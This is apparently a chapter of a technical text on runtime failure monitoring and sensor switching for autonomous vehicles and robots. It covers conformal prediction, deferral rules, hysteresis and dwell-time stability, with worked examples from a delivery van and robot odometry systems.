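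But an unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong output. A model may easily recognise a bright purple lorry even if it has never seen one before. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that many unfamiliar observations do not lead to failure, and that a robot's actions can be temporarily uncertain during a successful run. Its method therefore uses both the unfamiliarity of observations and the uncertainty of actions to predict failure.

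The opposite error, trusting a wrong output because the input's features resemble those of the training data, is more dangerous. A pedestrian half hidden by a parked car at dusk may produce features close to those of thousands of training images, and the network may still fail to detect her. The features can also omit what has changed. Telling cars from lorries doesn't require a network to represent haze, so a network trained for that task may produce similar features for a foggy image and a clear one.

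### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's past errors into a range or a set of answers with a stated probability of containing the truth. It works with any model and needs only labelled calibration examples that the model did not train on.

Suppose the van's developers want a range for the camera's distance estimates that misses the true distance at most 10% of the time. They collect 99 calibration examples and record the size of the error in each, in metres, as its *score*. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. If the threshold is 2.4 m and the camera later estimates 40 m, the system reports a range of 37.6 to 42.4 m.

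The 90th score is the right one because of a simple argument about ranks. Together with the new case there are 100 scores. If the new case is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90 in 100 chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the calibration scores. In general, with *n* examples and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score in place

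k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The system then outputs every class whose score is within the threshold, which may be one class or several.

The range or set is guaranteed to contain the truth with at least 90% probability if the calibration examples and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. This probability is an average over random draws of both the calibration examples and the new case. For a particular set of 99 calibration examples, the actual coverage (the share of new cases in which the range contains the truth) will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust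 Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this average guarantee from a stronger one, which requires a correction but holds for most individual calibration sets.

The guarantee also holds only on average across conditions. If 95% of the van's driving is in clear weather and 5% is in fog, coverage of 94% in clear weather and 14% in fog averages to 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90. The system meets its 90% target even though it is wrong 86% of the time in fog. The guarantee doesn't ensure that errors are spread evenly over time either, so a 10% error rate could mean six minutes of continuous errors in an hour's drive.

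Developers can calibrate separately for fog and for night, but the van must then detect which condition it is in, and the developers need enough examples of each. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives a finite threshold only if there are at least 9,999 examples per condition. Successive video frames of the same road are too similar to count as separate examples.

### What happens to the guarantee when conditions change

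If the developers collect all their examples in clear weather, the rank argument fails when the van enters fog. Errors tend to be larger there, so the new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank and will often exceed the threshold. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) calibrated a classifier on 300 clean ImageNet images with a coverage target of 90%, then tested it on images with artificial fog. Coverage was 80.3% in the lightest of five fog strengths, 67.0% in the middle one and 40.5% in the densest.

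Averaged over all 15 distortions in the study, the prediction sets grew only from 2.7 classes at the lowest strength to 3.3 at the highest, while coverage, the share of sets that contained the correct class, fell from 78.7% to 29.8%. To reach 90% coverage at the highest strength, the sets would have had to contain about 339 of the 1,000 classes. A monitor that treated a small set as a sign of certainty would have had little basis for triggering a handover.

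Correia and Louizos also propose a repair, which gives more weight to the calibration examples that best match unlabelled images from the new condition. The better of their two versions raised coverage at the highest strength to 84.0%, with about 266 classes per set. A set that large is useless for steering, but it would at least indicate that the van's software can't identify what is in the image. The main experiments used 300 images from the new condition. In a separate test on wildlife photographs, 30 were enough for a clear improvement with at least 100 calibration examples. A camera records 30 images in a second, but they would be nearly identical, and the software still has to compute the weights while the van is moving.

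A change in conditions can also make the ranges too wide. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) predicted the movements of road users in nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. After calibration on traffic slower than 5 m/s, coverage was 89.7% for slow traffic and 99.8% for faster traffic. The paper treats this as confirmation that the guarantee needs exchangeability but not identical distributions. This is wrong because exchangeable cases always come from the same distribution, as Correia and Louizos explain. The faster traffic happened to be easier to predict because it moves in straighter lines, so a van that trusted the calibration would only have been too cautious, whereas in fog the ranges are too narrow.

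Other methods keep a guarantee by preparing for the worst case. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) does this for changes up to a size that the designer must assume in advance. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested mixtures of 26 kinds of data. Standard conformal prediction missed its target on some mixtures, while a worst-case threshold met it on all of them but produced prediction sets that were far too large. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) instead generate artificial data for the new environment and allow for the difference between artificial and real data. They have shown this only in a simulator, and the van would still need to identify which environment it has entered.

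### Rejecting a case and handing it to someone else

Once a system has a confidence score, it can accept the model's answer in some cases and reject it in others. This is called *selective prediction*, and two numbers describe how well it works:

share accepted = accepted cases / all cases

risk = wrong answers among accepted cases / accepted cases

If a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and the system accepts every answer, the risk (the error rate among accepted answers) is 10%. If the system accepts only the 800 most confident answers and 24 of those are wrong, the risk falls to 3%. A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk further but sends more cases to the fallback. Developers plot risk against the share of answers accepted and use the curve to choose a threshold.

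That curve, too, is specific to the data on which they measured it. In one of their tests, Ovadia and colleagues mixed genetic sequences from familiar and unfamiliar bacteria. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct. In driving, *Centaur* (2025) used uncertainty to find the scenes in which a planning network would fail on navtest, a driving benchmark. Its best measure flagged 62.8% of the failures, and the rest would have passed as acceptable. Centaur also adjusts the planner during operation to reduce its uncertainty, but in one example the planner gave a bad path such high confidence that the adjustment did not change its choice.

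Selective prediction takes no account of who or what receives the rejected case. *Learning to defer* does. Its rule is to hand over a case *x* if

P(recipient wrong | x) + cost of handing over < P(model wrong | x)

Imagine a hand-painted sign at a roadworks, which the model misreads with a probability of 5% and the remote operator with a probability of 1%. If the delay counts as much as another 2%, the van should ask the operator, since 3% is less than 5%. In fog the model may be wrong 20% of the time, but an operator who sees only the fogged video may be wrong 30% of the time, so asking would make things worse. A simple rule to hand over whenever confidence drops below 90% gets both cases wrong. (In the fog, the van has the further option of slowing down or stopping, which needs its own place in the comparison.)

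To learn such a rule, developers need cases for which they have the correct answer, the model's answer and the recipient's answer. They then train the system to minimise errors in the answers it uses. Such data are expensive to collect, and an operator who has just looked up from another task may do worse than one in a study. Robot monitors often don't account for how well the recipient would do. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots, computes a score and sets the threshold with conformal prediction. When the score exceeds the threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over, whether or not that person would do better.

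### Whether the warning comes before the failure

Most studies test whether low confidence goes together with errors. For a handover, the alarm must also come before the error. A few recent experiments have measured this timing in robot arms controlled by *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

In *LM-X* (2026), the network also predicts how far off its own movements are likely to be. The researchers recorded ten failures in each of seven tasks on real robots, such as inserting a battery or folding cloth, and marked when each failure began. With the alarm set so that it also went off in 10% of successful runs, it came an average of 0.93 seconds before the failure, or 1.54 seconds if the network had first trained on more than 20,000 hours of robot data. This may be enough for a robot arm that only has to stop, but in the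 time budget for the car in fog, deciding, transferring and settling took 1.8 seconds after detection.

The average does not show how many failures came without a useful warning. The signal responds to difficulty as well as to failure. In one example, the signal crossed the alarm threshold while the robot aimed at a part and again when the robot began to insert it, but the insertion succeeded. A robot that handed over control at each crossing would have interrupted a run that needed no help. The researchers did not use the signal to trigger any response, and they state that it does not certify safety in unfamiliar conditions.

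In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) looked more closely at when failures begin. SAFE learns from labels for whole runs, so it treats the normal first seconds of a failed run as part of the failure. Ma and colleagues went through 1,500 simulated runs by hand and marked the moment when the robot first clearly deviated from its task. They trained their detector on three tasks and tested it on seven others. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen failing moment higher than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

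| Model controlling the robot | Successful runs | FailureSpot | SAFE | Shah and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 81.4% | 0.905 | 0.766 | 0.698 |
| π₀-FAST | 61.4% | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.745 |
| OpenVLA | 53.8% | 0.665 | 0.677 | 0.634 |

The table gives the better of two versions for FailureSpot and SAFE. At its most accurate setting, FailureSpot's average alarm came before the average start of a failure. This is encouraging, but very early alarms in some runs can offset late ones in others. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that even a useless detector can achieve an excellent detection time by raising an alarm immediately in every run.

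An alarm triggered by erratic movement cannot warn before that movement starts, so *VLA-FAIL* (2026) pairs two detectors on six real tasks. One catches many failures, including dangerous ones, and the other can warn earlier because it does not rely on erratic behaviour. Evidence from AI agents carrying out long tasks, a field further from driving, is less favourable. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested five measures of uncertainty on such agents. None had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through the task, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. The best reached 0.85 only at the end, too late for a warning to prevent anything.

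Choosing a fallback may also require knowing what kind of failure is coming. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested three versions of a failure monitor on a real robot. They identified the type of failure in 54% to 57% of cases on tasks they had trained on. On new tasks they managed 13% to 22%, about the same as guessing, which would be right 20% of the time.

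### When the monitor fails together with the model

A handover is most necessary in conditions that the model handles badly, and its monitor is often unreliable in the same conditions. Both usually learned from the same data, and many monitors use the model's own features as input. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones, while its monitor catches 90% of the errors in clear weather but only 40% in fog. The model's error rate is then 20 times higher in fog, but the rate of undetected errors is 120 times higher, rising from 0.1% of images to 12%.

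The experiments show signs of this. Correia and Louizos's sets stayed small while their coverage fell sharply, and the monitors that had to identify the type of failure did no better than chance on new tasks. In Ma and colleagues' tests, all three detectors in the table did worst on OpenVLA, the model that failed most often. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Ma and colleagues suspect that their method, FailureSpot, did worst on OpenVLA because that model plans only one action at a time, which leaves the method without a useful signal.

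A robot can also move steadily while failing. Ma and colleagues observed that π₀ often repeats the same unsuccessful grasp, with closely matching plans from one attempt to the next. When they trained detectors for π₀ only on signs of inconsistent or unusually large movements, the AUROC on new tasks was 0.31 for one version and 0.42 for the other. Both are worse than guessing, probably because the robot moved more steadily when it was failing than when it was working normally.

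The best remedy is a monitor that does not share the model's inputs or its training. The van's radar can monitor the model's distance estimates, because an unfamiliar scene that misleads the camera model does not directly affect a radio echo. But the radar will usually not reveal that the model has mistaken a pedestrian for a post.

Training on labels that mark when a failure starts also helps. These labels accounted for part of FailureSpot's gain over SAFE on π₀ and π₀-FAST, and Ma and colleagues needed them for only 15% of the runs from the three training tasks. However, they can cover only the kinds of failure that people have already observed.

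Some evidence also suggests that a monitor can work without reading the model's internal features. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared monitors for two driving networks. For LaneSegNet, which draws a map of the lanes, a monitor that read the network's internal features predicted large errors with an AUROC of 0.780, while one that used only its outputs reached 0.825. For VAD, which plans the vehicle's path, a monitor that used the internal features reached 0.868, while one that used the vehicle's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924.

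This makes it easier to keep the monitor separate, for example on its own processor. But a monitor that uses a network's outputs still depends on that network, and both may have been trained on data from the same roads and weather. The results show that good predictions did not require access to the inside of the model in those tests, but not that the monitor would keep working in fog that was new to both it and the model. To test that, researchers would have to expose both to the same new conditions and count how often the monitor misses the model's errors.

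## Deciding when to switch and when to switch back

A monitor's output varies from one check to the next even when nothing in the scene changes, and the switching logic has to turn that unsteady signal into a choice between modes. Suppose the delivery van's monitor scores the camera image from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect) ten times a second, and the van uses a single threshold:

```
every 0.1 s:
    if score < 0.5:  mode = RADAR
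    else:            mode = CAMERA
```

If noise gives the scores a standard deviation of 0.05, this rule works well in clear weather, when the true quality is about 0.9. In thin fog with a true quality of 0.6, noise pushes 2.3% of the scores below the threshold. The van returns to the camera at the next good score, so it changes mode about every two seconds. At a true quality of 0.5, it changes mode five times a second. Noise alone can therefore cause chattering, even in uniform fog.

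Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, study groups of robots that switch between central planning and local rules. They point out that each switch begins a period when neither mode's guarantees hold.

### Persistence checks

A *persistence check* waits for several alarms in a row before it acts:

```
every 0.1 s:
    if score < 0.5:  bad = bad + 1
    else:            bad = 0
    if bad >= 3:     mode = RADAR
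```

If a monitor runs ten times a second, waiting for three alarms in a row delays a switch by 0.2 seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 6 m. The wait filters out most isolated false alarms. The monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 36 false alarms an hour. If the errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is one in a billion, or about one unnecessary switch in three years of continuous driving.

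But errors in consecutive camera frames are rarely independent. Suppose that 0.1% of checks still give a false alarm, but each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The 36 false alarms an hour then come in about 18 bursts. A quarter of these last at least three frames, so the van switches away from the camera unnecessarily four or five times an hour. To do this less than once in 100 hours, it would have to wait for 12 alarms in a row, which takes 1.1 seconds instead of 0.2. Developers therefore need to measure how long false alarms last on recorded drives, as well as how often they occur.

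Persistence also delays the response to weak but real problems, because a single good score resets the count. If fog makes the monitor raise an alarm in only 60% of checks, it takes nine checks on average to get three alarms in a row. A rule that requires three alarms in any five checks can still trigger when some checks raise no alarm, but it lets more false alarms through. The delay matters most when the alarm concerns an obstacle. For example, to avoid reacting to false alarms, Uber built a one-second delay into the braking of the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

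### Hysteresis

Persistence slows chattering down but does not stop it. If the van needs three bad scores in a row to leave the camera and three good ones to return, and the true quality is exactly 0.5, it still switches every 1.4 seconds on average. *Hysteresis* separates the two decisions by using a stricter threshold for the return:

```
every 0.1 s:
    if mode is CAMERA and score < 0.5:  mode = RADAR
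    if mode is RADAR  and score > 0.7:  mode = CAMERA
```

At a true quality of 0.5, the van now switches to radar almost at once, and noise brings it back to the camera only about once an hour. The worst case is a true quality of 0.6, midway between the thresholds and two standard deviations from each, where the van still switches about every four seconds. If switching also requires three scores in a row beyond the relevant threshold, and the noise is independent, the interval rises to more than two hours. Separate thresholds and the three-score requirement work much better together than either does alone.

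Hysteresis doesn't delay the switch away from the camera if the designer creates the gap by raising the return threshold. If fog clears slowly and the quality rises by 0.02 a second, the van returns to the camera ten seconds later than it would with a single threshold. Lowering the first threshold instead makes the van leave the camera later, which is usually more dangerous than returning late.

### Minimum dwell time

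A *minimum dwell time* blocks every switch for a set period after the last one:

```
every 0.1 s:
    if time since last switch < 3 s:  keep the mode
    else:                             apply the rules above
```

This limits the van to 20 switches a minute, however noisy the score is. But if the van has just returned to the camera when it enters another fog bank, it must keep using the camera for up to three seconds, or 90 m at 30 m/s. Designers can avoid this by applying the dwell time only to returns, so that the van can leave the camera at any moment but must stay on radar for at least three seconds. However, this doubles the maximum number of switches.

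Zhou and Hunt tested a combination of the three rules on simulated robots that carry out transport tasks in batches. When the central planner takes too long for several batches in a row, the group switches to a faster but less efficient planner. If that is also too slow, the robots follow local rules with no central planner. The group switches back after a set number of successful batches. The controller did not switch rapidly back and forth when the workload rose permanently, came in pulses or oscillated.

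In a second simulation, which varied the number of robots, the group stopped using the best planner when it finished fewer than 80% of its batches on time. The group switched from the second planner to local rules only when that planner's on-time rate fell below 50%, because this change is more disruptive. Zhou and Hunt drew the planning times from distributions fitted to benchmark runs and used no physical robots. The results show that the switching logic works when the signal behaves as the designers expect, but they give no evidence about correlated sensor faults.

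### How switching can make two stable controllers unstable

Frequent switching can also make a vehicle unstable, even if each controller is stable by itself. A stable controller brings errors back to zero, but many let one kind of error grow briefly while another shrinks. Switching at the wrong moments can make that error keep growing.

Take two imaginary controllers that act on two errors, *x* and *y*. The equations give the rates at which the errors change:

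Controller A: x′ = −0.1x + y, y′ = −10x − 0.1y

Controller B: x′ = −0.1x + 10y, y′ = −x − 0.1y

Under controller A, an initial error of 1 in *x* becomes an error of about 3 in *y* after half a second (ignoring signs) and an error of 0.9 in *x* after a full second. The error keeps moving between *x* and *y* as it slowly dies out. Controller B also reduces the error by about 10% a second, but its error is larger when it is in *x*.

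If the vehicle switches every half second, controller A turns an error of 1 in *x* into 3 in *y*. Controller B then takes over and turns it into 9 in *x*, and A takes over again. Although neither controller has malfunctioned, the error grows ninefold every second and is about 60,000 times its original size after five seconds.

Testing each mode by itself therefore cannot show that a system is stable when it switches. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) explains that for systems with only two such quantities, it is enough to examine each constant mode and every periodic switching pattern. As the title indicates, this is not enough in general. A real vehicle has many more than two quantities, so a test that switches at regular intervals can miss a dangerous irregular pattern.

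### The average dwell-time condition

The remedy is to let each controller run long enough to undo the growth that a switch can cause. To calculate how long, engineers describe the error with a *Lyapunov function*, V, a single number that is zero when the vehicle is where it should be, positive otherwise, and always falling while its controller runs. Each controller has its own function. For the pair above, V can be 10x² + y² under A and x² + 10y² under B.

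Two constants then matter. The decay rate λ (lambda) is the slowest rate at which V falls between switches, so V shrinks at least by a factor of e^(−λt) in a time *t*. The constant μ (mu) is the largest factor by which V can rise at a switch, when the new controller's function replaces the old one. After a time *t* with N switches,

V(t) ≤ μᴺ × e^(−λt) × V(0)

Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, limit the number of switches in any interval of length *t* to

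N ≤ N₀ + t/τₐ

Here τₐ is the *average dwell time* and N₀, the *chatter bound*, allows for some quick switches. If the number of switches stays within this limit, the growth from switching is slower than the decay when

τₐ > ln μ / λ

where ln is the natural logarithm. Hespanha and Morse proved that a sufficient average dwell time always exists for a suitably bounded set of stable linear systems, and this formula follows from the conditions in their argument.

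With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the average dwell time must exceed (ln 4)/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. If the vehicle switches every two seconds, V can rise by a factor of 4 at each switch but may fall only to 37% of that value before the next one, so the upper limit on V grows by 47% each time. If it switches every four seconds, the limit falls by 46% each time. For the unstable pair above, μ is 10 and λ is 0.2, so the average dwell time must exceed about 11.5 seconds, far longer than the half second used there.

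The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates it may still be stable. A poor choice of the Lyapunov function V also makes the required time longer. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) computes bounds on this time using linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

Hysteresis can produce a long enough average dwell time without a timer. Hespanha and Morse analysed a rule that compares *m* candidate controllers by a running total of squared errors, in which old errors lose weight at a rate *r*. The system changes controller only when the current controller's total is at least 1 + h times the smallest total. This guarantees an average dwell time of ln(1 + h)/(r × m). With two controllers and a rate of 10% a second, that is 2 seconds for h = 0.5 and 3.5 seconds for h = 1. Earlier proofs for this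 kind of rule relied on switching eventually stopping, which rarely happens when the sensors are noisy.

### What the condition assumes

The condition requires every mode to be stable, but a fallback may limit errors only briefly. A vehicle without an outside reference has to rely on *dead reckoning*, which estimates its position from its own measured motion, and the error in that estimate keeps growing. For such cases, *Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic* (2021) combines a minimum time in stable modes with a maximum time in unstable ones. Suppose V grows at 0.25 per second during four seconds in an unstable mode, and the other constants are as in the example with μ = 4. The stable mode must then last at least 7.5 seconds to offset that growth and the effect of the two switches.

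The basic formula also ignores delays and assumes that the vehicle's actual errors do not jump at the switch. Vu and Morgansen show in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* that a system whose feedback and switching signal arrive late needs upper limits on those delays as well as an average dwell time. If a switch suddenly moves the estimated position by a metre, the formula does not cover the additional error unless the designer includes it.

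Engineers also need to distinguish a minimum dwell time from an average one. A vehicle that tests show is stable when switches are always at least three seconds apart may be unstable when they are three seconds apart only on average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025) show this with a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*. The formula with ln μ and λ, however, covers both cases because its derivation depends on the number of switches, not their spacing.

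Stability also doesn't guarantee safety. If V is a sum of squares and μ is 4, each switch can double the error, so three quick switches could turn a sideways error of 0.1 m into 0.8 m. The van may then leave its lane even though the system is stable and the error eventually dies out.

### Hazards that require an immediate switch

A dwell time of 2.8 seconds is more than half of the 5 seconds the car in the earlier example had in clear weather, and longer than the 2 seconds it had in fog. A car that has just returned to normal operation may need to switch to emergency braking at once. Hespanha and Morse also warn that if the system is nonlinear (its response is not proportional to the error), the error under an unsuitable controller can grow without limit before a fixed dwell time ends.

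An average dwell time allows some flexibility because its chatter bound permits an early switch if the vehicle switches less often afterwards. It is simpler to exempt the switch to a stopping controller from the timer and forbid switching back until the vehicle has stopped. With μ = 4, that switch can raise V fourfold, after which V falls without interruption. The vehicle must still be in a recoverable state, from which the stopping controller can bring it to a safe stop.

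### Hard switching and blending

So far, the van has used one sensor at a time. This *hard switching* is easy to understand and completely excludes a bad sensor, but it can make the estimate jump. If the camera puts the car ahead at 90 m and the radar puts it at 80 m, the estimated distance drops by 10 m when the van switches from camera to radar. A controller that uses two estimates 0.1 seconds apart, one from each side of the switch, will calculate that the gap is closing at 100 m/s.

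*Blending* moves weight gradually from one estimate to the other. If the van does this over one second, the estimate falls smoothly, but the controller still receives a false closing speed of 10 m/s. A designer can reduce the false speed to 2 m/s by blending over five seconds, but the bad sensor then influences the estimate for longer.

The *interacting-multiple-model filter*, a common method for tracking moving objects, calculates the weights from the data. It runs several Kalman filters at once, each with a different assumption about the object or the sensor. Before each reading, it mixes their previous estimates according to the probability that the situation has changed from one assumption to another. Each filter then makes its own prediction and compares it with the reading. The weight of filter *j* becomes

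wⱼ = cⱼLⱼ / Σᵢ cᵢLᵢ

where cⱼ is the probability of its assumption before the reading and Lⱼ, the *likelihood*, measures how well its prediction fits. The combined estimate is the weighted average of all the filters' estimates.

Suppose one filter assumes a healthy camera with an expected error of 1 m, and another assumes a degraded camera with an expected error of 10 m. Before a reading, the probability that the camera is degraded is 5%. If the residual is 4 m in both filters, the reading is about 275 times as likely from a degraded camera as from a healthy one, and the probability of degradation rises to 94%. If the camera has a 5% chance of changing from either state to the other between readings, a subsequent residual of 1 m lowers the probability of degradation to 57%, a second lowers it to 18%, and a third to 4%. The system therefore stops relying on the camera after one bad reading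 but needs several good readings before relying on it again, because a degraded camera can also produce a small error by chance.

Blending fails when the estimates are incompatible. Suppose one estimate places the van in the centre of the left lane and another places it in the centre of the right lane, 3.5 m away, with equal probability. The average position is on the line between the lanes, which matches neither estimate. The combined standard deviation is 1.76 m even if each estimate is accurate to 0.2 m, because it includes the distance between them. A planner that uses only the average ignores this uncertainty and will correct for a position the van does not have. The planner should keep both possibilities and choose an action that is safe for either, such as slowing down without steering, until more evidence arrives.

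### KILVO

Two papers posted in August 2026 describe robots that use different combinations of these methods. Both are about *odometry*, the continuous estimation of a robot's position and orientation from its own sensors.

*KILVO* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for humanoid robots that combines leg-joint sensors, an inertial measurement unit, lidar and a camera. The system switches mode when a sensor stops sending data. The timeout is 0.05 seconds for the joint sensors, which report 1,000 times a second, and 0.3 seconds for the lidar and camera, which report ten times a second. The system can therefore miss about 50 joint readings, but only three lidar scans or images, before it switches. It also switches when lidar points are badly distributed or when the camera finds too few usable points.

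KILVO's modes depend on which sensors still work and on which sensors rely on each other. When lidar fails, KILVO also stops using the camera, even if the images are perfect, because it interprets them with a map that the lidar builds. The robot then has only its joint sensors and inertial unit. A designer who planned for the loss of one of the four sensors would overestimate the redundancy, since losing lidar removes two.

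KILVO keeps checking a lost sensor and can start using it again, but it returns to a mode that uses more sensors only while the robot's acceleration stays close to that of an ordinary step. This prevents it from readmitting a sensor during the shock of a foot hitting the ground, when measurements may be poor.

Gao and colleagues tested KILVO by deleting sensor data from recorded walks. In one walk of just over nine minutes, they permanently removed the camera after 350 seconds and the lidar after 500 seconds. When the robot returned to its starting point, the estimated position was wrong by 0.33 m, compared with 0.013 m when all sensors worked. In another walk, they removed the joint sensors, the lidar and the camera for ten seconds each at different times. The final error was 0.0165 m, compared with 0.0093 m without failures. While the joint sensors were missing, KILVO's output fell from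 1,000 estimates a second to ten, which could matter more for a controller that keeps the robot upright than a few millimetres of added error.

These results show that the estimator can keep working when data are missing and recover from short losses. However, deleted data are easy to detect because a timeout catches every loss. A lidar that kept sending plausible but wrong distances would be a harder test. The final error also doesn't show how large the error was earlier in the walk. And because the walks were recordings, a bad estimate could not make the robot fall.

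In a separate test in a corridor with little for the lidar to detect, KILVO switched modes intermittently after 80 seconds, then stayed on joint and inertial data from 154 to 160 seconds. This looks like mild chattering, although Gao and colleagues report no harm from it. The acceleration condition would not prevent it, because a lidar signal can vary around its threshold while the robot walks smoothly.

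### Super Odometry

*Resilient Odometry via Hierarchical Adaptation* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; also published in *Science Robotics* in 2025) describes Super Odometry, which mostly blends sensors and can weight the same sensor differently in different directions. This helps in a long, featureless corridor, where lidar accurately measures the distance to the walls, floor and ceiling but gives little information about how far the robot has moved forward, because the walls look the same everywhere. Rejecting lidar completely would throw away good sideways and vertical measurements.

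Super Odometry determines which kind of motion each lidar point helps most to measure. There are six: movement along three axes and rotation about them. The confidence for one direction is

6 × points for that direction / all points

so an even distribution gives 1 for each. If only 20 of 600 points help with forward motion, its confidence is 6 × 20/600 = 0.2. The system then relies more on the camera for forward motion while keeping lidar's weight in the other directions. Because the formula uses only proportions, it would give the same score for 6 evenly distributed points as for 6,000, so by itself it cannot detect a loss that affects all directions equally.

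The team tested the reweighting by covering parts of the lidar with cardboard. When they covered the sides, the lidar's weight for sideways motion fell to 60% and the camera's rose to 40%. Covering the front and back had the same effect on forward motion. When they covered the lidar completely, its weight fell to 10% in every direction and the camera's rose to 90%. The largest position error in the 600-second test was 0.184 m.

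Blending alone would leave a failed sensor with a small influence. If a sensor with a weight of 10% is wrong by 5 m, it still moves a simple weighted average by 0.5 m. Super Odometry therefore adds a hard switch to its blending, which disables a sensor completely once its contribution stays below 10% for more than 2 to 4 seconds. The team chose these values by experiment, and designers can adjust them. At 4 m/s, a speed the robot reached in a corridor test, it covers 8 to 16 m in those 2 to 4 seconds.

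If both lidar and camera fail, for example in dense smoke, a neural network estimates the motion from inertial data alone. The team trained it on more than 100 hours of data from different robots and people carrying sensors. In one test, a vehicle drove figures of eight between smoke and clear air, and the system moved between lidar and inertial estimates several times by blending them instead of making a hard switch. In the longest single test, a legged robot walked 2,966 m across a university campus in about 46 minutes, through darkness, smoke, glass corridors and steep stairs. The system's final position estimate was off by only 0.2 m.

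That is strong evidence that the whole system can cope with many changes of conditions in one run, but Zhao and colleagues do not isolate how much of the accuracy comes from gradual blending. To measure that, they would have to repeat the run with hard switches and compare the jumps as well as the final error. According to the team, the inertial fallback can keep the system working for at most a few minutes when every other sensor has failed.

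### Why returning needs stronger evidence

After a failure, a good reading is less reassuring than the same reading was before. The check for a covered lens in the earlier example misses 5% of covered lenses and passes 99% of clean ones. In normal driving, with one lens in 1,000 covered, a single pass leaves a probability of about 0.005% that the lens is covered. If an alarm has just raised the probability of a covered lens to 50%, one pass lowers it only to just under 5%. The lens has to pass four times in a row to bring the probability back to 0.005% or lower, and more often if the errors are correlated.

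Switching away from the camera too late is also more dangerous than switching back too late, because the van may hit something in the first case and usually just drives slowly for longer in the second. Switching back is another handover, with its own transfer and settling, so doing it too early adds two switches while conditions are still changing.

Waiting to switch back can cause problems, however, when the fallback gets worse over time. In Zhou and Hunt's robot groups, position errors and outdated maps accumulate while the robots work by local rules, and the group has to reconcile them when it returns to central planning. Returning too early may do more harm than good, but every further delay makes the reconciliation harder. The system may also have lost the means to judge when to return. A central planner can order robots to fall back while it is still in contact, but once the radio link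 is lost, the robots need a sign they can observe themselves, such as the signal coming back.

The type of evidence matters as much as the amount. If a sensor must agree with the vehicle's own estimate before it can be used again, a wrong estimate may keep a healthy sensor out of use, as on HAKUTO-R Mission 1. The van can instead keep its camera running while it drives on radar, and check whether the motion of the cars the camera detects matches the radar's measurements.

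For the van, a complete rule might look like this:

```
every 0.1 s:
    if score < 0.5:  bad = bad + 1    else:  bad = 0
    if score > 0.7:  good = good + 1  else:  good = 0
    if mode is CAMERA and bad >= 3:    mode = RADAR
    if mode is RADAR  and good >= 30:  mode = CAMERA
```

The van switches from the camera to radar 0.2 seconds after the first bad score, but it needs 30 good scores in a row to switch back, which takes 2.9 seconds from the first good one. If fog patches arrive every two seconds, it stays on radar until it has left the fog bank. If the gaps last four seconds, the van would still switch back and forth, returning to the camera about a second before each new patch. A designer can reduce this switching by doubling the required number of good scores after every failed return, to 60 and then 120, and resetting it to 30 only after several minutes of clear driving.

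## Carrying position, tracks and control state across the switch

When the van's rule selects radar, the radar software has to take over the state the camera software has built up. The table lists what the new component needs and what happens when an item is missing, out of date or wrong.

| Item | Missing | Stale | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity | The new controller has to wait for its own estimate | The vehicle steers from where it used to be | The vehicle steers towards the wrong place |
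| Uncertainty | The software has to guess how much weight new readings deserve | An estimate that has become worse keeps its old, small error | The software rejects good readings or accepts bad ones |
| Coordinate frame | The software cannot relate the numbers to the vehicle | A sensor that has moved since its last calibration misplaces objects | Every object appears shifted or rotated |
| Timestamps | The software cannot allow for movement since the measurement | An old clock correction gives every reading the wrong age | The software corrects errors that do not exist |
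| Object histories | Moving objects look stationary | Predictions continue a course that the object has left | One object inherits another's path |
| Controller's internal state | The command jumps | The command fits an earlier slope or load | The vehicle brakes, accelerates or swerves for no reason |

The uncertainty matters as much as the estimate. Suppose the camera's last estimate in the fog puts the car ahead 4 m too far away, but still has a standard deviation of 0.5 m from clear weather. The radar is accurate to 1 m. Its first reading gives d² = 4²/(0.5² + 1²) = 12.8, above the threshold of 9, so the residual test rejects a correct reading. With a realistic standard deviation of 4 m, d² would be about 0.9, and the radar would correct nearly all of the error.

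The copied estimate may also contain data that the new component already has. If the camera software used some radar readings and the radar software combines the resulting estimate with the same readings, it counts them twice. Combining two copies of an estimate with a standard deviation of 1 m as if they were independent would reduce the calculated standard deviation to about 0.7 m, although no sensor has measured anything new.

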